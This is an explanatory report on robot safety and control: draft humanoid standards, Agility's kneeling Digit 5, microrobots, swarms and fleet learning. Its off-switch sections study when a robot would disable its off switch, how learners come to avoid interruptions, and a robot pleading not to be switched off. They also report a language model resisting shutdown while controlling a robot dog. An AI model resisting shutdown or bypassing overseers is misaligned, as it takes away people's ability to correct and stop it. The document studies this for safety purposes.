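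ISO 25785-1 was still a draft in 2026. Comments on the working draft closed on 21 June 2025, according to ISO. In March 2026, the German standards body DIN began a project to adopt the standard, and by June ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft (stage 30.20). A wider enquiry and final approval normally follow that stage, so publication before 2027 looks unlikely. In October, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that standards for humanoids without fences were far from ready, although such robots were due to leave their cages within 18 months.

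The draft's stated scope includes all significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Its detailed rules on stopping may still change, and manufacturers have no duty to follow a draft. The finished standard will not apply to care homes, because they are not industrial sites. It also excludes robots that people ride, dangerous loads such as molten metal, and robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. The standard that deals most directly with falling robots therefore covers neither the resident in the robot's arms nor the pan of hot oil.

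### A humanoid that kneels

Without waiting for the standard, Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, a humanoid for factories and warehouses that can work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people with new sensors and artificial intelligence, and avoids collisions by stopping or sitting down. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves.

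In a promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) compares this to cowering. Kneeling makes mechanical sense because a robot with its legs folded and its weight near the floor has less far to fall and needs less effort to balance. This brings Digit 5 closer to a safe state before anyone has pressed a button. The robot can also move out of the way or stand still while someone passes.

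For cases when a robot doesn't respond, Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics, a safety company. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a hand-held pendant with which a manager can stop a robot immediately, and systems that help the robot detect people its own sensors miss, which could help at blind corners. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, so if the robot took that long to kneel, it would have to detect the person from at least 2.8 metres away.

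Agility calls this arrangement "cooperative safety", meaning that people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. It suits a warehouse where people pass by occasionally. In a care home corridor, someone is nearly always close, so a robot that knelt for everyone would have little time to deliver tea. It also could not kneel while carrying a resident. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. A care company whose robots don't need to climb stairs would do better to buy wheeled ones. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so it has no record yet outside demonstrations.

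### The off-switch game

Pendants and safety controllers can stop the motors whatever the robot's policy does. But a robot that can plan ahead may be able to influence whether anyone can use them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why it might do so: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that selects whichever plan delivers the most coffee will favour plans in which it stays switched on, even if it has no survival instinct.

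*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a robot would do better not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, carry out an action without giving the human a chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

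Suppose a care robot is considering whether to clear a resident's tray. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that she has finished, which would make clearing the tray worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.4 that she has not, which would make it worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits for a carer who never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The expected value of waiting is

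0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting, even though the robot estimates that the action is probably right. The carer's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and the robot has no reason to interfere with her switch.

Carers do make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, she lets a good action go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. The value of deferring becomes

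0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring is greater than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the carer decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her. The threshold is 0.4 because that is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own judgement, so deferring helps only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the robot would.

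With the same payoffs, a more confident robot has less to gain from a person's judgement:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never better |

The last row is the important one. A robot that is certain the action is good gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by deferring. If it is certain the action is bad, it gets 0 by switching itself off and −10e by deferring. The robot gains nothing by deferring in either case, and any risk of human error (e > 0) gives it a reason to bypass the person.

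A robot could be certain of its goal but unsure of the facts. It might know that residents should keep their trays until they have finished, but not whether this resident has finished. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that a robot with perfect knowledge of what a person wants may lack some fact that the person has. Such a robot would still gain from deferring if it recognised that it might be missing something, but the dangerous case is a robot that is wrongly certain of both its goal and the facts.

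This suggests that developers should make robots less confident, but only up to a point. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Robots that were more uncertain than that had a stronger incentive to defer but were less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for a humanoid with an open-ended range of tasks. The basic game ignores the value of the human's time. If each question led to lost work worth 5, the tray-clearing robot would do better to act without asking, even with a carer who never made mistakes.

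People's mistakes in the game are also simpler than real ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a version in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error and any belief the robot might hold. Neither paper shows that a robot should obey everyone who can reach its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

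A deeper limitation is that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If it had other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needed to know and then deciding for itself. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looked for more general conditions under which an agent would not interfere with its shutdown button. He proved three theorems, using "prefer" to describe an agent's pattern of choices, regardless of its internal workings. The first shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The second shows that agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The third shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to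 influence whether the button is pressed later.

These theorems show that a robot which reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one of the conditions, but they do not prove that useful robots will resist being switched off. On a first look, Thornley found no condition for which it was clear both that developers could train a useful agent to break it and that breaking it would help keep the agent stoppable. The results apply least well to robots that simply imitate recorded movements, since these do not compare the consequences of being on or off, and matter more for robots that plan towards a goal.

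Evidence from actual robots is limited. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ambiguous instructions may be the cause, since a text-only replication published by BlueDot found no resistance in 100 runs once the instructions clearly put shutdown first.

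### Learning to avoid interruptions

A robot can also learn to avoid being stopped without any model of people or switches. This can happen in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Carrying earns a higher reward because it matters more to the owner. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the robot earns nothing.

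If each trip counts as one job, carrying boxes now earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. The operator only wanted to keep it out of the rain, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning. Similarly, a care robot that staff often stop near one resident's room might learn to neglect that resident.

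Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not have this lasting effect. In the long run, it should act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They first treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's actions, so that it does not become part of the task. When someone presses the button, a separate policy takes over, such as one that halts the robot. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates.

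Two standard learning rules give different results. Both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received and the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all possible next actions

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action the robot actually takes

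Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the next action and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and an imposed halt is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1 however often the operator steps in, because it uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually comes next, including an imposed halt. If the operator halts the robot half the time, Sarsa's estimate for going outside settles around 0.5, which is lower than its estimate for sorting.

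Orseau and Armstrong proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, as Q-learning already is. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the imposed one. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that could master any predictable environment, which counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

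The proofs have demanding conditions. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, and it must keep trying every action in every situation. A robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to try again. Interruptions must also leave enough room for exploration, so the robot has to ignore some of them at first, and the chance that pressing the button works approaches certainty only over time. No care home could accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails. Developers could do this early training in simulation, where ignoring the button harms nobody.

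Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly without storing such estimates, are also easy to make safe. This gap is significant because developers often train legged robots to walk with such methods. The paper also leaves scheduled stops for later work. A robot that shuts down at two every morning should finish carrying its load beforehand, without resisting the shutdown or ignoring it.

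In the off-switch game, a press of the button is evidence that the robot was about to do something the person did not want, whereas a safely interruptible learner learns nothing from the press, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. Each approach is right for some stops. If a carer stops a robot because of a fire drill, it should deliver lunches as usual the next day, but if she stops it because it is taking away a half-eaten meal, it should learn from the stop. The robot cannot tell these cases apart from the press of a plain red button, so staff would need some way to record why they pressed it.

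### When people hesitate to press the button

A robot with a reliable off switch and no tendency to avoid being switched off can still stay on because a person is reluctant to use the switch. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching ...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions about their preferences. They believed they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's responses from a script.

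The experiment varied how sociable the robot was and whether it objected to being switched off. With some participants it joked and talked about itself, while with others it kept to the task. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told all of them that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged about half of them, chosen at random, not to switch it off and said it was scared.

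Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. Among those who tried to switch it off, people who had heard the objection waited an average of 10.0 seconds and the rest 4.7 seconds. A sociable manner made no significant difference to whether people switched the robot off. People waited longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had kept to the task suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

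Some participants left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong. The voice had presented switching off as optional, and leaving the robot on would do no harm, so the experiment cannot show that a carer would hesitate while a robot was hurting someone. Thirty of the 43 switched the robot off despite its plea. But a delay of five extra seconds would be serious if a carer had only three seconds to act.

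Switching the robot off was also difficult in practice. Nao shuts down only if a person holds its button down, while a short press only makes it report its status. The experimenter had shown everyone this beforehand, yet of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help. An emergency button should work on the first press, without anyone having to remember instructions.

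Manufacturers can avoid the emotional problem by not building robots that plead on their own behalf. But robots should still be able to object when stopping them would endanger someone. A robot holding a resident above her bed, for example, should warn the carer that cutting its power would drop the resident, and offer to lower her first. The carer needs to be able to trust that warning, which will be harder if she has heard other robots beg to stay on for no good reason.

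## Small, soft and numerous robots

A carer who wants to stop a humanoid can see it and walk up to it, but she could do neither with a robot the size of a single-celled organism. People can often reach soft robots and swarms, but may not be able to predict how the robots will respond to a command.

### A robot smaller than a grain of salt

In December 2025, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan unveiled the smallest programmable robots that can act on their own. Each measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), smaller than a grain of salt (Penn Engineering, *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots*, 2025). *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how these flat, rectangular chips work.

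The robot has no battery and is powered by light, which it collects with solar cells that cover most of its surface. Its power budget is about 100 nanowatts. University of Michigan's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025) gives 75 nanowatts, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what a smartwatch needs. The light has to deliver at least 200 watts per square metre. Direct sunlight is several times stronger, while office lighting provides only a few watts per square metre.

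The onboard processor has room for 32 instructions of 11 bits each, 16 bytes of data and four one-byte registers. The total is 512 bits, enough for 64 letters of ordinary text. To fit useful programs into this space, the designers gave the processor single instructions for whole actions. For example, one instruction measures the temperature and stores the result, and another repeats a movement a set number of times.

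The robot swims without moving parts. It has four platinum electrodes, and a voltage between them creates an electric field in the surrounding fluid. *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024) explains that the field pushes on charged particles close to the robot, which drag the water with them, and the flow carries the robot along. Each electrode can be positive or negative, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Two produce no movement because all four electrodes are at the same voltage. The other 14 make the robot go straight, turn on the spot or follow an arc, and a program can combine these movements into any path on a flat surface.

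A lamp sends programs to the robot as flashes of light. It first flashes a passcode, and the robot then reads the flashes that follow as bits and writes them to its memory. An initial program sets up the electrodes, and another defines the task. The robot can then run on its own clock without further instructions.

In 56 trials, the robots typically moved at 3 to 5 micrometres per second. At that speed a robot needs at least a minute to cover its own length, and a quarter turn takes 5 to 15 minutes. Lassiter and colleagues also put robots in cooled fluid that slowly warmed to room temperature. The robots measured the temperature and signalled it with a pattern of wiggles, which the team watched through a microscope and decoded. The readings agreed with those of an ordinary probe.

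Another test came closer to autonomy. The program made a robot turn on the spot if its latest temperature reading was higher than the one before, and swim in an arc if it was lower. When the team cooled one part of the dish, the robot swam until it found a warmer region. When they reversed the temperature difference, it swam back. The robot only compared two numbers, but no person chose or approved its movements.

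The publicity went a little further than the results. Penn Engineering mentions groups that travel like a school of fish, at up to one body length per second, but those were the simpler robots tested by Hanson and colleagues, which had no processor. An outside computer tracked them and aimed light at their motors. The advertised price of a penny each is an estimate for mass production, and Lassiter and colleagues put the current cost at under a dollar. In GRASP Lab's *This tiny swimming robot can think for itself* (2024), the physicist Daniel Goldman, who was not involved, pointed out that the robots swim in a clean, flat dish, which he compared to a children's paddling pool, while the real world is three-dimensional and much messier.

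### Robots steered by magnets

Most microrobots have no computer, so people steer them from outside. *Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-developed example, a magnetic capsule made at ETH Zurich. Its makers call it a microrobot, although at 1.69 millimetres across it is too large to count as one here. The capsule is a ball of gelatine containing a drug, iron oxide particles that respond to magnets, and tantalum particles that show up on X-rays.

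A doctor releases the capsule from a catheter, and electromagnets on either side of the patient's head then guide it. The magnets can pull it against a flow of up to 21 centimetres per second. In faster blood, the flow carries the capsule and the magnets only nudge it into the right branch at each fork. This worked in more than 95% of tests in a Y-shaped channel, at flows of up to 84 centimetres per second. The team also tracked capsules through pigs' arteries and steered them into a fluid-filled cavity in sheep's brains. *Magnetic nanorobots in oncology*, a 2026 review, places magnetic robots of this kind at the animal-testing stage.

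The capsule has no autonomy, so whoever controls the magnets controls it. But it moves too fast for anyone to steer it by reacting to what they see. In a silicone model of a patient's arteries, one capsule entered the chosen branch within 53 milliseconds, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds to react. An X-ray machine taking 30 images per second would capture only one or two images of the turn. The operator therefore has to set the magnets before the capsule reaches the fork. Wiener's argument suggests the same remedy for any machine faster than its supervisor.

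If a capsule goes astray, a rapidly alternating magnetic field can heat its particles and dissolve the gelatine within 40 seconds. Landers and colleagues describe this as a safety mechanism, but it is too slow to serve as an emergency stop. Blood flowing at 37 centimetres per second covers almost 15 metres in that time, so the capsule would have lodged somewhere long before it dissolved, and it would release its drug there.

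The magnetic system gives people control as long as the patient lies between the electromagnets. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robots need only a suitable lamp, which makes them much easier to use. But once someone has programmed one, they control little beyond the lamp.

### Seeing, addressing and recovering them

Supervisors need to know where a robot is. According to *Translating Milli/Microrobots with A Value-Centered Readiness Framework* (2025), doctors can follow robots larger than about a tenth of a millimetre one by one with standard imaging, while smaller ones often work in swarms. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployment and clearance of microrobots for localized therapy* that images of robots deep in the body are also weak and noisy.

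A supervisor cannot tell which program a robot is running just by looking at it. Campbell, Skelil and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem at the same two universities. In *Scalable reflective communication for microscopic electronics*, they coated tiny electrodes with a polymer whose reflectivity changes with voltage, so that a chip can send a message by changing its brightness. They used this method to read temperatures from microchips, and they estimate that 10 to 1,000 signals per second would be enough to report the contents of a microrobot's memory. At one bit per signal, reading all 512 bits would take between half a second and 51 seconds. A supervisor could then check a robot's program directly instead of inferring it from the robot's behaviour.

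Sending a command to one particular robot is also difficult. In the paper by Lassiter and colleagues, each robot recognises two passcodes, one common to all robots and one common to its type. An operator can therefore reprogram every robot or every robot of one type, but not one faulty robot among a thousand of the same type. Both universities' announcements say that each robot has its own address, which is more than the paper describes.

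Magnetic robots have a similar problem because a magnetic field acts on all of them at once. Lequy and Menzel (2026), in *Magnetically Driven Elastic Microswimmers*, propose a solution, so far only in theory. Their swimmers consist of three magnetic beads joined by two elastic links, and a designer could tune each swimmer to a different field strength and frequency. One field could then control several swimmers independently.

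*Multistable energy landscapes for adaptive microscopic machines* (Lim et al., 2026) describes walking robots built at Cornell University that are less than a tenth of a millimetre long. Each has a magnetic head and two tail panels on flexible hinges. Four of them walked in different directions under the same magnetic signal, and one changed course after bumping into another. This is useful if the robots need to spread out, but it also means that an operator cannot predict where each robot will go from the signal alone.

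A researcher can easily recover the robots from a dish by sucking them up with a pipette. To remove them from a patient, doctors may be able to draw magnetic robots towards a catheter, or use robots that break down by themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that the fragments may also cause harm, and they found no agreed standard for how much material may stay in the body. A small residue in the blood vessels of the brain could be worse than a larger one in the gut.

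These problems grow with the number of robots, and treatments may need many of them. Gu and Nelson, in *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, note that a single microrobot is often not enough to deliver a drug. If a doctor injected 100,000 and recovered 99% of them, 1,000 would remain in the patient. She might not know how many remained without an accurate count of the robots she had recovered.

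### What seven micrograms can do

Small robots are harder to control, but they can do less damage. If a robot keeps its shape, its mass falls with the cube of its length, so one that is ten times shorter is a thousand times lighter. A robot from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan measures 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 millimetres, a volume of 0.003 cubic millimetres. Silicon weighs about 2.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre, so the robot weighs about 7 micrograms, too little to bruise anyone who walks into it. A million of them would weigh 7 grams and fit in a teaspoon.

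The robot is also very easy to stop, and no humanoid has an off switch as simple and reliable. It loses power when the light goes out, and it hardly coasts because water resists motion at that scale as strongly as tar does at ours. One switch stops every robot in the dish, whatever program it is running and whether or not anyone can see it.

Someone has to control the light, and operators cannot control sunlight. But a robot that escaped into a sunlit puddle would travel less than two centimetres in an hour. It would move even more slowly in a patient, because body fluids conduct electricity roughly a thousand times better than the salt solution Hanson and colleagues tested. They found that speed is inversely proportional to the fluid's conductivity, so the same current would barely move the robot.

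The argument from mass is weaker for robots that work inside the body. Stopping is safe in a dish, but a robot that stops in a narrow artery may block it. Wang and colleagues list clots, inflammation and damage to the vessel wall among the possible effects of material left behind. The harm then depends on where the robots are and what they carry, which are hard to infer from their weight.

Larger robots are also starting to need less outside equipment. *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026) describes a tiny flying robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that no longer depends on a laboratory's motion-capture system. Carrying its own electronics makes the robot more useful outside the laboratory, but people can no longer ground it by switching off the motion-capture system.

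### Soft bodies

A soft robot is safer to touch because its body gives way. Suppose a moving arm with mass m and speed v hits someone and compresses like a spring of stiffness k. The energy of its movement, ½mv², goes into the spring, and the peak force is

F = v√(km).

A 2-kilogram arm moving at one metre per second would hit with a force of about 316 newtons if its stiffness were 50,000 newtons per metre. If the arm were 100 times softer, the force would be about 32 newtons. A soft arm also spreads the force over a larger area of skin. These are considerable advantages in a care home, and they don't depend on software working correctly.

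The same softness makes the arm harder to control. In this example, the stiffer arm yields by about 6 millimetres and the softer one by more than 6 centimetres. Even a light push from a carer could move the softer arm away from the cup it was reaching for.

Six numbers describe the position of a rigid arm with six joints, and sensors in the joints measure all of them. A soft arm can bend anywhere along its length, so no short list of numbers describes its shape exactly. The shape also depends on what the arm is carrying and touching, how warm the rubber is and how the arm has just moved. Engineers often simplify by treating each section as an arc of a circle. This works reasonably well in free space but fails when the arm leans on something, which is when an accurate prediction matters most.

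Softness can also protect the robot. *Built to Take a Hit* (Owens, 2026) describes a butterfly-sized flying robot whose flexible wings and soft actuator (the part that moves them) let it recover from collisions and even crushing. Swatting a small flying robot may therefore not reliably stop it.

Magnetic robots clearly show the trade-off between softness and control. Diao (2026), in *科研人员破解微型机器人磁控难题*, explains that rigid ones respond well to commands but cannot get round bends in a blood vessel, while soft ones can change shape but respond poorly and have little strength. A team at Tsinghua University combined the advantages of both by linking rigid pieces with rotating joints, so the robot bends only where its designers want it to. One uniform magnetic field moves the robot and switches it between ways of moving. The robots navigated a model of a curved blood vessel and delivered cargo in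 a pig's stomach that had been removed from the body.

The team also built versions less than a millimetre long. Once the magnetic field was strong enough, their speed rose almost linearly with its frequency, so an operator can predict what a command will do. The relationship also depends on the thickness of the fluid, which means the robot's speed gives a rough measure of that thickness. The team did not test the robots in a living animal, where pulsing blood and moving tissue would make prediction harder.

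### Why one robot cannot turn a swarm

A swarm is a group of many robots whose collective behaviour arises from local rules that each robot follows. Small robots suit swarms because they have little power to spare for computing. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of drones weighing less than 50 grams, explains that local rules can achieve complex goals without the heavy computation of central planning. *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles* (2025) gives the example of "smarticles", simple robots that can move towards light as a group without central control.

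A command to one member of a swarm may have very little effect on the group. Suppose 50 robots are heading north, and at each step every robot adopts the average heading of the whole group. An operator turns one robot 90 degrees to the east and then lets it follow the rule again. From the next step on, all 50 robots head 90 / 50 = 1.8 degrees east of north.

If the operator holds that robot on its new heading, the others will eventually follow. But the gap between them shrinks by only 2% at each step, so halving it takes about 34 steps. In a real swarm, each robot usually responds only to its neighbours, and the change tends to spread even more slowly.

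This resistance also protects a swarm from brief faults. If one robot's compass fails for a moment, averaging keeps the other 49 almost on course. But a robot whose compass stays stuck on the wrong heading would slowly turn the whole group, just as a persistent operator would, because robots following this rule cannot distinguish a faulty heading from an operator's correction.

People influence a group of robots more by changing a rule or setting that every robot uses than by changing a single robot. *细如发丝机器人“携手”改变周围环境* (Liu, 2026) describes an array of 54 microscopic paddles at Cornell that pump fluid together. Two circuits measure the temperature and communicate with each other to keep the paddles in step. The paddles pump one way above a set temperature and the other way below it. Changing that setting would affect all 54 paddles, whereas bending one paddle would make little difference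 to the flow.

Designers can also keep some central control. *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms* (Nandi, 2026) describes small boats that assemble themselves into larger structures. Each boat controls itself, but a simple central planner coordinates the group. Such a planner gives people one place to send a command, but its failure affects every boat.

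### What happens when people direct swarms

The fan-out formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, so it does not fit a swarm that a single command can redirect. Researchers have therefore studied whether people's commands help. In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) asked people to direct 50 to 200 simulated robots searching for objects. Some people selected groups of robots and gave them orders, while others placed beacons that influenced any robot nearby.

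In open spaces, the robots did better without human direction. In cluttered spaces, people who selected groups of robots did best, presumably because they could see ways round obstacles that the robots could not find by following their local rules. Beacons seemed more promising for larger swarms because the operator did not have to keep choosing which robots to command. The experiment suggests that human control improves a swarm's performance only when the person has useful information that the robots lack, which is also the condition for deferring to a person in the off-switch game.

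The timing of commands also matters. A swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a new command sent before then can leave it in a worse position than if the operator had waited. Researchers call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, tested whether people could learn when to redirect a simulated swarm that was changing formation. With practice, participants came close to the best timing, and they did better when the display showed how far the robots had got towards agreement.

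An operator who has learned to wait for a swarm to settle may also wait when something has gone wrong. An emergency stop should therefore go directly to every robot, without depending on the swarm's rules to pass it on. A lamp above a dish of microrobots reaches all of them automatically, but a swarm of drones needs a radio signal that reaches every drone.

### Machines that copy themselves

The most famous fear about tiny robots is that they might multiply. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986), an engineer who helped to found nanotechnology, imagined a molecular machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before then, but he feared that machines able to feed on plants and animals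 could destroy the living world first. This became known as the "grey goo" problem, and an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy brought it to a wider public in 2000.

Drexler later revised his view of how such technology would develop. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argued that molecular manufacturing does not require free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Tiny machines fixed inside a factory could do the work, and they would be unable to move around or live off natural materials. A factory could make parts for another factory without any risk of a runaway process. Phoenix and Drexler did not rule out grey goo, but they thought it would be very difficult to build and that hardly anyone would have a reason to try. They still recommended banning it, though they were more worried about new weapons.

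Current microrobots do not raise the problem, because Drexler's calculation assumes a machine that can copy itself, and they cannot. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot cannot pick anything up, and its 512 bits of memory could not hold a description of its own circuits. A commercial chip factory makes the electronics, and a laboratory then adds the electrodes and cuts the robots free with plasma.

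The closest thing to an exception is made of living cells. In *Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) made small clusters of frog cells that swam and pushed loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimming clusters. The process stopped after a few generations and worked only while the researchers kept supplying loose frog cells.

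## Robots that go on learning after they are deployed

A microrobot runs the same program until someone sends it a new one. A larger robot's policy may change far more often, because its developer can retrain it on data from robots at work. This lets developers correct faults that nobody found before the sale. But a robot in a care home may then be running a different policy from the one that passed the safety tests.

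### Four kinds of learning

People use the word "learning" for four different processes:

- training before sale, in which a developer adjusts the policy using recorded data and then ships it
- adapting within one task, in which the robot uses what has just happened, such as a failed grasp, to choose its next action, while its policy stays the same
- individual learning, in which one robot's experience changes that robot's policy
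- fleet learning, in which a central computer pools the experience of many robots and sends all of them an updated policy

Only individual learning and fleet learning change the policy of a deployed robot. Rachman and colleagues note that most robots in use in late 2026 are still single-purpose machines, which do neither kind of learning. All robots with a vision-language-action model are trained before sale, and they can often adapt within a task because the model keeps receiving new camera images.

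Fleet learning is now being tested in large trials. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed AGIBOT robots restocked groceries, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes for four hours. A central computer pooled their experience, about 60 robot-hours, and sent every robot a new policy after every 50 training steps. On the longer tasks, the average score rose to 91%, compared with 68% for a policy that only imitated people. A step that was slightly flawed or needed a second try earned half marks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used training fleets of up to 96 robots, with no experts supplying extra examples of the right action.

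Individual learning seems to be the rarest of the four in commercial use. One robot meets only a small share of the situations a fleet does, so it improves slowly, and few buyers would want each of their 200 robots to have a different policy.

### Learning from practice at Physical Intelligence

The American company Physical Intelligence uses a slower cycle. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model of the same name that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Robots then practised each task, and the company used a method called RECAP to retrain the model after each batch of attempts.

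During a batch, a human operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people label every attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate from the camera images how much work remains. The developers can use these estimates to judge each action in the recordings, including good actions in failed attempts.

The reward is simple. Each step costs 1, a success costs nothing more, and a failure adds a large penalty. For an attempt that is going well, the value V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The "advantage" of a stretch of movement is

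A = reward during the stretch + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the value function estimates that a robot needs 300 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later the estimate is 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original estimate. If it has instead crumpled a sleeve and the new estimate is 290, the advantage is −50 − 290 + 300 = −40, so it is 40 steps behind.

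During retraining, each example carries a text label that marks its advantage as positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The policy learns both kinds of action, and when the robot is working, the developers prompt it for the positive kind.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. In box assembly, however, successes per hour fell after the first round of 960 attempts, then rose to double the original rate after the second.

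The policy stays fixed while the robots work. Each round of retraining starts from the original pre-trained model and uses all the data collected so far, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to prevent drift from one version to the next. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such a cycle allows independent checks between updates. Amin and colleagues chose to update in batches for convenience and see continuous updating as a promising next step, but it would make the robots harder to test.

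### Practising in simulation with Gemini 4 Argon

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose AI model, can practise without moving the robot. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how it directed the four-legged robot Spot to throw drink cans into a pedal bin. Spot has to balance on three legs to press the pedal. After the robot picked up a can, Argon practised the movement in a physics simulator, using a virtual copy of the bin that Argon had built. The real robot then checked its foot position with its cameras, pressed the pedal and made sure its hand was over the opening before letting go.

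In another demonstration, Argon used a robot arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside, without any training on that task. It had instructions to look again and try another way if a grasp failed, which is adaptation within a task.

A simulated Spot can fall a thousand times without hurting anyone, but its training is only as good as the simulation. If the real pedal is stiffer than the simulated one, the robot may lose its balance. *Physical AI* describes simulated experience as useful for comparing plans and predicting risks, but not as a substitute for measuring what physically happens or for independent safety mechanisms.

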